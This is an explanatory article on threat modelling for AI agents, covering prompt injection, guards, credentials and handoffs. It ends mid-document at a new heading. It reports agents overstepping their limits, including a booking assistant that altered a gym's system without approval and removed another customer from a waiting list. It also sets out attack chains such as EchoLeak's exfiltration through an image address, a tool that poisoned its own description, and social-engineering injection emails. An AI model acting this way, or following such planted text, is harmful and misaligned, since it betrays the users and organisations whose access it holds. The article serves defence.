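# Threat modelling for general-purpose AI agents: prompt injection, guards, workspace policy, brokered credentials and handoff

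## What does a threat model for an AI agent have to cover?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until it finishes a task. The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, querying a database or running a command. Agents work in mailboxes, company files and source code, using access that a person or organisation has delegated to them. They also read a lot of text written by strangers. The central problem of agent security is that anyone who can influence that text may be able to misuse the agent's access.

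Security teams often approach a new kind of system by writing a threat model. *Agentic AI* (2025) is a catalogue of threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance. It describes threat modelling as a structured, repeatable way to find and reduce security risks, based on four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Methods for answering these questions have existed for years, but they were developed for conventional software, and OWASP thinks they need extending to fit AI. Much of the difference between agents and conventional software comes from how an agent runs.

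### The agent loop

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, a coding agent that works on the user's own computer, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains its operation in detail. Other agents vary in the particulars but follow the same cycle:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive at this step. It holds the developer's instructions, definitions of the available tools, and the user's request.
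2. The harness sends the context to the model, which generates a response.
3. The response is either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the context.
5. The harness sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no further tool call.

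Codex attaches a role to each item in the initial context. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. This order indicates how much weight an item's content should have, but it doesn't block requests the way an operating system blocks access to a file without the right permission.

Text also accumulates in an agent's context. In Codex, each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A sentence from a web page that the agent read at the third call is therefore still in the context at the hundredth. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter representation of the conversation, so a document can still influence the agent after its original text is gone.

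The third detail is the scope of the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections the agent's code can use. The Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Users can connect other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, but those tools run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. The statement "the agent runs in a sandbox" can therefore be accurate and still omit much of what the agent can do.

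### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for an AI agent has five parts: assets, attackers, entry points, trust boundaries and harms. Assets are the things worth protecting, such as data, money, working services and the right to speak in someone's name. For each attacker, the team lists what that person can read, write or send before breaking into anything. With agents, the weakest attackers deserve particular attention, because being able to send one email may be enough to place text in the agent's context. Entry points are the routes by which an attacker's data reaches the system. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Harms are what the organisation would suffer if an attack succeeded.

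Most security work divides harms into three kinds: loss of confidentiality (someone learns a secret), loss of integrity (someone alters data or behaviour) and loss of availability (something stops working). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards agency, uses the same three for agents. NIST limited its questions to systems whose actions leave lasting changes outside the agent, which is a sensible test of whether a full threat model is worth the effort.

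A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an inbox, and a sink is a capability that does harm if misused, such as sending mail. An agent with many sources but no sinks can mislead its user but do little else, so threat modelling mostly means finding paths from sources to sinks.

### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) described the underlying weakness long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating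 system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but could not specify which one it was using for which file. A deputy in this sense is a program that acts for others with legitimate authority, and an attacker confuses it by getting it to use that authority on the attacker's behalf. Checking for the forbidden file name would not have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write to them. Tymshare first added a way for the program to switch explicitly between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred what operating system designers call a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and carries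 the right to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a token for the billing file, which a user with no right to that file would not have had.

An agent that reads an outsider's email while holding an employee's access is a deputy in the same position. OWASP describes a narrower case, in which the agent has higher privileges than its user and the user tricks it. It recommends confirming that whoever submits a prompt has authority for the requested action. This works for OWASP's example, an agent that runs privileged database queries for people who could not run them directly. The same check would not stop an attack through the email, because the employee who asked for a summary of the inbox is entitled to search it and send messages, and the harmful instruction came from someone with no account. A threat model for an agent therefore has to record who wrote the instruction that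 led to an action as well as whose account was used to carry it out.

Hardy also observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler its licence. Connecting a new tool to an agent can have the same effect on instructions and settings that nobody has changed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario of this type. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent acts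 under its own trusted identity, so the organisation is slow to detect the attack.

### A running example

The staff of a hypothetical software company share an assistant. It reads staff mail, support tickets and the code repository, and it can send mail and change code. It passes billing questions to a second agent, which can look up invoices and issue refunds. One day an employee asks the assistant to deal with a ticket from a customer who says the company charged them twice. The assistant reads the ticket, passes the question to the billing agent, receives the answer and writes to the customer.

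The assets include the contents of the mailboxes, customers' personal details, the source code and any passwords developers have left in it, the money that can be paid out as refunds, and the company's reputation as an email sender. The logs are also assets, since an investigation depends on them. There are more entry points than the company may expect. Anyone on the internet can send mail, and any customer can open a ticket. Text enters the repository from contributors and outside software libraries. Tool suppliers write the descriptions and results that enter the context, employees write requests, and the billing agent sends back replies as text.

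Five defences sit at the boundaries between these parts.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Defence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text to the assistant's context | Mail, tickets, repository files, tool results | Defences against prompt injection (text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend) |
| Harness to model, and back | The full input, the response, each proposed tool call | Guards: checks that inspect this traffic and can block it |
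| Harness to tools and network | Tool calls on their way to execution | Workspace policy: the company's central rules on tools, data, destinations and actions |
| Tool call to a service that requires a login | Requests to the mail, ticket and code services | Credential broker: a service that holds the secrets and uses them for the agent, or issues short-lived, narrow substitutes |
| Assistant to billing agent, and back | A task, with some context and authority | Controls on the handoff |

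The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes probabilistic controls, such as trained classifiers that flag attacks, from deterministic ones, such as limits on files and network connections (*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, 2026). A classifier lowers the chance that an attack gets through. Restricting network connections limits the damage if the model follows a malicious instruction, but doesn't stop it from following one. The Forum points out that the same injection may achieve little against an agent with narrow permissions but lead to data theft if the agent can reach the whole filesystem and stored passwords.

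Two paths in the example are easy to overlook. First, the assistant reads the same repository it writes to, so text that gets into the code today can return to the assistant's context next week. Second, the billing agent receives only what the assistant sends. If the customer's ticket falsely claims that a manager approved a refund, the assistant may pass on the claim in its own words, with no sign that it came from the customer.

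The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The company has already gone beyond that advice, because its assistant can read every mailbox and change production code. Many organisations will want such an assistant anyway, so the example is worth working through.

### Four origins of harm

Threat models for agents tend to begin with a malicious outsider, who has no account and doesn't need one. One threat model in OWASP's catalogue concerns an office copilot with access to mail, files and a calendar. An attacker's hidden text leads the copilot to search the user's data for something sensitive and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. The copilot has permission to take every step, and a calendar is easy to overlook as a channel for stolen data. In the running example, an outsider can reach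 the agent in the same way through the public ticket form.

Users are a separate case because their requests arrive by the proper route. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is outside the privileged IT group and was not authorised to delete logs. The attack needs no hidden text because the agent relies on its own permissions instead of the user's. Careless users can also do damage by granting more access than a task needs or by approving confirmation requests without reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such approval steps may create only an illusion of oversight.

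An attacker who compromises a tool or supplier starts from inside the system. A hostile tool can run malicious code, and it can also inject instructions because its results go straight into the agent's context. One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the running example. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up customer accounts, and adds another company's scheduling component without examining its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on authorisation decisions it stored at start-up, the attacker can call account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. The result is financial fraud, made possible by three ordinary mistakes that have nothing to do with language models.

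An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

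NIST instead sorts threats by the condition of the model, into attacks through hostile data, models with a planted backdoor, and sound models that still misbehave. For a company deploying an agent, sorting by the person or part at fault is more practical, because the useful control depends on which it is. A guard that looks for injected instructions would have found none in the gym case. Verifying the employee's identity won't stop a hostile email, nor will vetting suppliers stop a dishonest employee. Narrowly limiting what the assistant can do helps against threats of every origin, but makes the assistant less useful.

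### The OWASP list

The best-known checklist is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. It joined an older OWASP list for language-model applications in general. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with input, and a board with members from bodies such as NIST and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because OWASP did not design the list around the five defences above. Several entries could reasonably be matched to different defences.

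| Entry | Meaning | Closest defence |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text turns the agent to an attacker's purpose | Prompt injection defences |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Hostile text persists in memory and shapes later behaviour | Prompt injection defences |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use | Guards on tool calls, then workspace policy |
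| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Natural-language input leads to the running of an attacker's code | Workspace policy, by way of a sandbox |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | Workspace policy, in part |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | Brokered credentials |
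| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Handoff controls |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads and grows through linked automation | Handoff controls, in part |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None of the five |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues aims of its own | None of the five |

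The last two entries fall outside because no boundary in the running example stops them. In ASI09, the failure is in the judgement of the employee who approves the harmful step. ASI10 concerns the model's own aims, which training and testing must address, although policy and narrow credentials still restrict what a rogue agent could reach. Two others fall partly outside. Workspace policy can restrict the assistant to tools on an approved list, but it cannot detect whether a supplier on that list has since been compromised. Handoff controls can slow an error that passes between two agents, but cascades also run through ordinary software that no agent controls.

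A list like this helps a team notice threats it would otherwise miss. For example, a team that has thought only about hostile email will come to ASI07 and remember the billing agent. OWASP (2025) fairly presents the list as a "clear starting point", but the list cannot measure risk in one deployment. The likelihood and harm of an attack depend on facts such as whether the assistant can only draft replies or can change production code, yet the entry for tool misuse is the same in both cases. NIST likewise told its respondents that not every threat applies to every agent system.

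The entries also don't each represent a separate attack. OWASP's companion catalogue to the Top 10 lists 17 threats, and its copilot threat model applies eleven of them. In eight of the eleven, the worked example starts with an indirect prompt injection, meaning one that arrives in content the agent reads. A company that reports "eight threats addressed" might therefore have dealt with a single weakness, and missing that weakness leaves all eight threats open. The evidence for the entries is also uneven. When they introduce the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six entries but none for identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

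### Who is responsible for what

The company in the example did not build the model and may not have built the harness. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security according to what each party can control. Model developers should anticipate how others are likely to deploy their models, assess the general risks, and keep working on resistance to prompt injection and memory poisoning. Some train models to rank instructions by origin, so that a system prompt outweighs text from third parties. Deployers, who put the agent in front of users, should run it in a sandbox, give it the least access the task allows, watch for unusual behaviour, validate inputs and outputs, and keep audit logs where appropriate. The Forum's brief also describes roles for the suppliers of tools and harnesses, the outside services that agents visit, and users, whose choice of permissions determines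 how much damage the agent can do.

The body that drew up this division represents model developers, and it leaves most of the firm, predictable controls to others. The technical reason is that limits on files, networks and accounts belong to the environment in which the agent runs, and the deployer usually owns that environment. The division is less clear in commercial products. OpenAI develops both the models behind Codex and the Codex harness, so a customer who installs Codex depends on one firm for the model, the agent loop and the sandbox.

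Each side also knows something the other doesn't. The developer can test how often a model follows injected instructions across thousands of tasks but does not know that this assistant can issue refunds through a second agent. The company knows this but cannot retrain the model. NIST asked respondents what documentation developers should pass downstream to close this gap, and whether some disclosures would create new vulnerabilities. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. It would be most useful for the example company to ask how the developer tested the model against injection, which tools were connected during testing, and which of those tools run outside the sandbox.

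## How can text that an agent reads end up directing it?

The assistant in the running example reads a customer's ticket to help the customer, but the ticket may contain an instruction to do something else. Harm follows if the model treats that instruction as though an employee had written it. Databases once had a similar weakness, and the way programmers fixed it shows what language models lack.

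### Instructions and data

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a web form asks for a surname, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of a query. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, which can change what the query does, perhaps making it return every customer's record. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as part of the command.

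A language model has no such blank. It receives the whole context, including the ticket, as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and predicts the next token from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads experienced web developers into expecting a fix like the parameterised query. He thinks there may never be one, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could in principle have fixed its compiler by tying each right to a particular file, but nobody knows how to make a model's behaviour depend on who wrote each sentence.

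Developers label the parts of a model's context by role, such as user or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly those labels affect a model's internal representation of roles. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it reflects for each token. They trained the probes on identical web text under different labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. In a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected the probes' estimates more than its label did. For the model's own reasoning, the probes gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85% with the original labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as user text.

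The researchers found the same pattern in several models when text that sounded like a user's request arrived under a tool label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. A label therefore influences the model, but an attacker can counteract it by writing the text in a different style.

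Agents also differ from databases in purpose, because an agent often has to act on what it reads, while a database never needs to treat a surname as a command. An employee who gives an assistant a customer's ticket wants it to do what the customer asks, within reason, and a coding agent should usually follow a project's configuration file. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 78 papers and found that defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks. Many defences did well in existing tests by suppressing what the agent read, which would make an agent poor at handling tickets. Even if instructions were perfectly separated from data, the agent would still need a way to decide which requests in the data it should carry out.

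### Direct and indirect injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), defines two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user deliberately gives the model malicious input. A jailbreak, which aims to get past a model's safety rules, is one type. In an indirect injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model later retrieves. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for instructions from a third party, which excludes the direct kind.

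At the example company, an employee who tries to talk the assistant into revealing a colleague's mail is attempting a direct injection, while a customer who plants instructions in a ticket is attempting an indirect one. An agent can refuse a harmful request from its user. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that when the request is legitimate and the ticket is hostile, the agent has to ignore the planted instruction while still using the genuine information around it. If it stops work whenever a ticket looks suspicious, no data leaks, but anyone can halt customer support by sending suspicious tickets.

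Indirect injection can arrive through anything an agent reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an agent that operates a web browser, lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) adds support tickets and tool results. Images and videos can also carry instructions, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* notes. A person looking over the same material may see nothing wrong. In 27 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues examined, the researchers tried to make the malicious text hard to notice.

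Tool descriptions can also direct an agent, even though they don't look like content, because they enter the context before the agent has called anything. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a blog post, recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to a second tool that supposedly supplied a random fact each day. The second tool later changed its own description to include instructions for using the first, and the agent began sending the user's messages to a stranger's number. The user had approved the WhatsApp tool, and the attack needed no approval for the other one.

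Code repositories hold comments, documentation and configuration files, and some agents load the configuration files at the start of every session. Stored memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks, can also carry text into later sessions. An instruction that gets into a configuration file or memory can therefore reach the agent again long after the original email or page is gone, so an investigator who looks only at what the agent read on the day of an incident may miss the cause. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that memory was among the targets when four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

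### Sources and sinks

Nobody can vet all of that text, so it helps to ask what each piece could cause the agent to do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) applies source and sink analysis to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source, often untrusted content, and a sink, often the agent's ability to send information to a third party, follow a link or use a tool. The attacks OpenAI sees most often try to get the assistant to take private information from a conversation and send it elsewhere.

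The example company has at least six pairs to worry about.

| Source | Sink | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from anyone | Sending mail | The assistant forwards private messages to the attacker |
| A customer's ticket | Replying to that customer | The reply contains other customers' details |
| A customer's ticket | Refunds, through the billing agent | The company pays out money it doesn't owe |
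| Mail or a ticket | Changing code | An outsider alters the company's software |
| A repository file from an outside contributor | Sending mail | Passwords left in the code leave the company |
| A supplier's tool description | Any of the above | Depends on the other tools connected |

The reply to a customer is the hardest of these to deal with, because using that sink is the agent's job. A rule against writing to unknown addresses would not help when the attacker is a customer waiting for an answer. The refund requires no private data, so it falls outside the "lethal trifecta", a popular rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison. The trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* applies it to a case described below. The rule is easy to remember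 and covers theft well, but a company that checked only for the trifecta would overlook fraudulent refunds and sabotaged code.

Removing either the source or the sink breaks a pair, but the choice matters. If the company stops the assistant from reading outside mail, strangers can no longer reach it that way, but instructions in tickets can still reach every sink. If it lets the assistant save drafts but not send them, no source can get data out by mail, including sources that nobody thought to list. A malicious ticket could still distort a draft, and a busy employee might send it unread. Removing sinks tends to be more dependable because a company usually knows its agent's tools better than it knows everyone whose words may reach the agent.

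The company can also separate the halves by task. David C reports a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant working on a customer's ticket could see that customer's invoices and answer that customer, but could not open staff mailboxes or change code. It also could not look up how colleagues had solved the same problem for someone else, which is a real drawback in customer support.

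OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT will have both sources and sinks. Its more modest aim is that no dangerous action or transfer of sensitive data should happen silently. Safe Url, one of the guards on a model's output, serves that purpose.

### EchoLeak

Sinks can be hard to recognise. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain, which takes its name from the researchers' name for the flaw:

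1. The attacker, who has no account, sends an employee an email. Its instructions to Copilot look like normal business content.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material and puts everything into one context.
3. Following the email, the model writes sensitive information from the context into the web address of an image in its answer.
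4. The employee's application loads the image automatically to display the answer, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

The employee did not click on anything. Copilot could not send email on its own, but data could leave through the way another program displayed its answers. A threat model that listed only Copilot's tools would have missed this route. The researchers got past each of the controls Microsoft had placed along it: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on the sites from which the application could load content.

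Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from a production system, though researchers did this as a demonstration.

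*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor to this attack, which a researcher reported to Microsoft in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but six months later outside mail could still direct Copilot, and data could leave without a click. Blocking the attack at its source would mean keeping outsiders' mail out of any context that also holds internal files. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options of this sort, with the drawback that answers leave out relevant mail.

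### Is prompt injection a form of social engineering?

Injections like the EchoLeak email, which contained nothing that looked like an attack, have become common. Early injections could be as simple as an instruction to AI agents placed in a Wikipedia article. According to OpenAI, models have since become less vulnerable to such commands, and the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through false pretexts.

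OpenAI illustrates this with an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email posed as a friendly follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and listed some plausible chores, including finding an employee's name and address in the inbox. It then said that the reader's AI assistant had authority to submit those details to a compliance system, and gave the system's address. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails, including a check of every source that might be relevant to the process for new employees. That figure applies only to this combination of email and request. The request probably helped the attacker a good deal, since it asked for exactly the sort of lead that the email offered. OpenAI elsewhere advises users to give narrow, specific instructions for this reason.

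If attacks look like this, spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. OpenAI responds by treating the agent like a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so other systems cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. The example company could do the same by giving the billing agent a refund limit that no wording in a ticket can raise.

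In a December 2025 post, OpenAI likened prompt injection to online scams and said that neither was likely ever to be fully solved. The news site The Decoder objects to this comparison in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and that training can make people more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which only the developer can fix. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes the failure look acceptable.

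The Decoder is right about the cause. People obey forged emails from their boss, but they don't mistake a stranger's letter for their own thoughts. Ye and colleagues measured something close to that mistake in models. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, adds that people have an interruption reflex. A restaurant worker who senses something is wrong stops and asks the manager, whereas a model tends to carry on.

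Neither side of this dispute mentions that prompt injection and fraud also differ in scale. Anyone with access to the model an agent uses can rehearse an attack on an exact copy of it, which a fraudster cannot do with a human victim. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to produce a highly successful injection against a version of Gemini 2.0 without added defences. They were looking for text that would work on many users at once.

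The charge of shifting responsibility is weaker. The December post ends by advising users to review confirmation requests and stay logged out of websites, but the March post, published after The Decoder's criticism, places responsibility on whoever designs the system. A refund limit, for example, protects the company however easily injected text can steer the model. The comparison is therefore useful for limiting the damage from injection, though it explains poorly why injection works. Waiting for the technical fix that The Decoder demands would be risky if David C is right that there may never be one.

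### Training models to resist

Developers can still make injection harder. One approach teaches the model to rank instructions by where they come from. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe an order of priority like the one in Codex, with tool results in last place. They define it as a procedure that starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and takes the roles in order of priority. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i would accept, then

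Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Each role can narrow the choices left by the roles above it but can't overrule those roles. Suppose the developer forbids the assistant to reveal one customer's details to another. A ticket that asks for such details conflicts with the rule, so under the procedure the assistant ignores the request. Now suppose a ticket asks for a copy of an invoice to go to a second address. If no higher instruction mentions second addresses, there is no conflict, and the procedure as written lets the request stand. An attack that poses as part of the task aims to make requests like this one, which no higher instruction covers.

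To train GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking, OpenAI's researchers wrote simple tasks in which a short program could check whether the model had obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. A second model acted as the attacker, writing a conflicting message and revising it in response to the current version of GPT-5-Mini's replies, within a fixed number of tries. The researchers then trained GPT-5-Mini on the results using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a reward. They included harmless requests that looked forbidden, since a model can otherwise score well by refusing everything.

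The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. The improvement is substantial, but when the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

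This kind of training also depends on the harness labelling text correctly. A model trained to give more weight to text with a privileged label will do so even when the label is wrong, so *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement. If the example company's harness pasted the text of a ticket into the employee's message, the training would make the model more likely to follow any instructions an attacker had put in the ticket.

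The other main approach is adversarial training, in which developers find attacks that work and train the model to withstand them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to test its Atlas browser agent. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before settling on a final version. In one attack it found, an email caused an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, then repeats the search.

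Google DeepMind's report from May 2025 shows how such training can look more effective than it is. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with correct responses. When they replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% against the older model to 18% against the new one. They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5. In a scenario where the attacker wanted a passport number placed in a calendar event, the best of these worked in 94.6% of test cases, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.0. In a similar scenario using email, the rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference between the two scenarios. The researchers also suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more vulnerable, because a model that follows instructions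 better can be easier to attack.

A parameterised query protects a database even against input that nobody anticipated. Adversarial training, by contrast, has to generalise from examples of attacks, and Shi and colleagues consider it impossible to list every attack. The attacker also acts after the defence is in place and needs only one weakness that the examples missed.

The variety of training examples matters as well as their number. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two automated attack tools as sources of data for training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to resist prompt injection. One tool broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while the other broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning on the larger collection, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded in 47.5% of tests, compared with 27.5% after training on the smaller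 one. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings tested. The researchers attribute this to both tools rewording a few tricks, so that many of the extra examples taught the model nothing new.

The test used only 40 tasks and was deliberately hard, because the researchers picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). Still, the result gives buyers good reason to ask any supplier who boasts of training on thousands of attacks how many different methods those attacks used.

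PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, rewards the attack tool for finding methods it hasn't used before. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task then succeeded on no more than 10% of the same 40 tasks, across three models, and the agents completed ordinary work about as well as before. Those attackers could watch everything the agent did. A customer of the example company would see only the replies, but could open many tickets. David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls because an attacker still refining an injection will probably cause some.

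## How often do these attacks succeed, and do they happen in practice?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Some count single attempts, while others count whole sessions or the tasks on which at least one attack worked, so the same agent can look fairly safe or very vulnerable depending on what they count. The rate also means little without the number of attempts, because a customer who can open many tickets can try many injections.

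### How a 3% success rate can defeat every agent

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for prizes totalling $171,800. They tried to make the agents leak confidential information, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions. Contestants could write to an agent directly or plant text in material it would read. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the success rates are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies.

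Just over 62,000 of the contestants' about 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Yet contestants repeatedly got every model to carry out the behaviours the organisers had targeted. When the researchers later replayed a selection of the attacks, nearly all agents broke their policies on most behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

Repetition explains part of the difference. The 3.4% counts attempts, while the later result counts behaviours, and an agent fails on a behaviour as soon as one attempt works. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

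1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 3.4%, this gives 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100.

Most models failed on almost every behaviour after only 10 queries partly because the researchers replayed attacks that were already known to work. They drew from a set of 4,700 that had succeeded in the competition and then passed a stricter automated judge. A single query from this set succeeded on between 20% and 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With p at 40%, the formula gives a 99% chance of success after 10 queries. The figure of 10 to 100 queries therefore applies to an attacker who already has a stock of proven attacks, and someone starting from nothing would need more.

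Such an attacker is realistic, because people can share and reuse attacks that work. To reuse one template from the competition, an attacker only had to swap in a different harmful request. The template succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers also counted by user session, which raised the overall success rate to 12.7%. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The difference was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injections succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%. Contestants chose their own methods, so the comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that the example company should worry more about what its assistant reads in tickets than about what employees ask it to do.

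### A competition for hidden attacks

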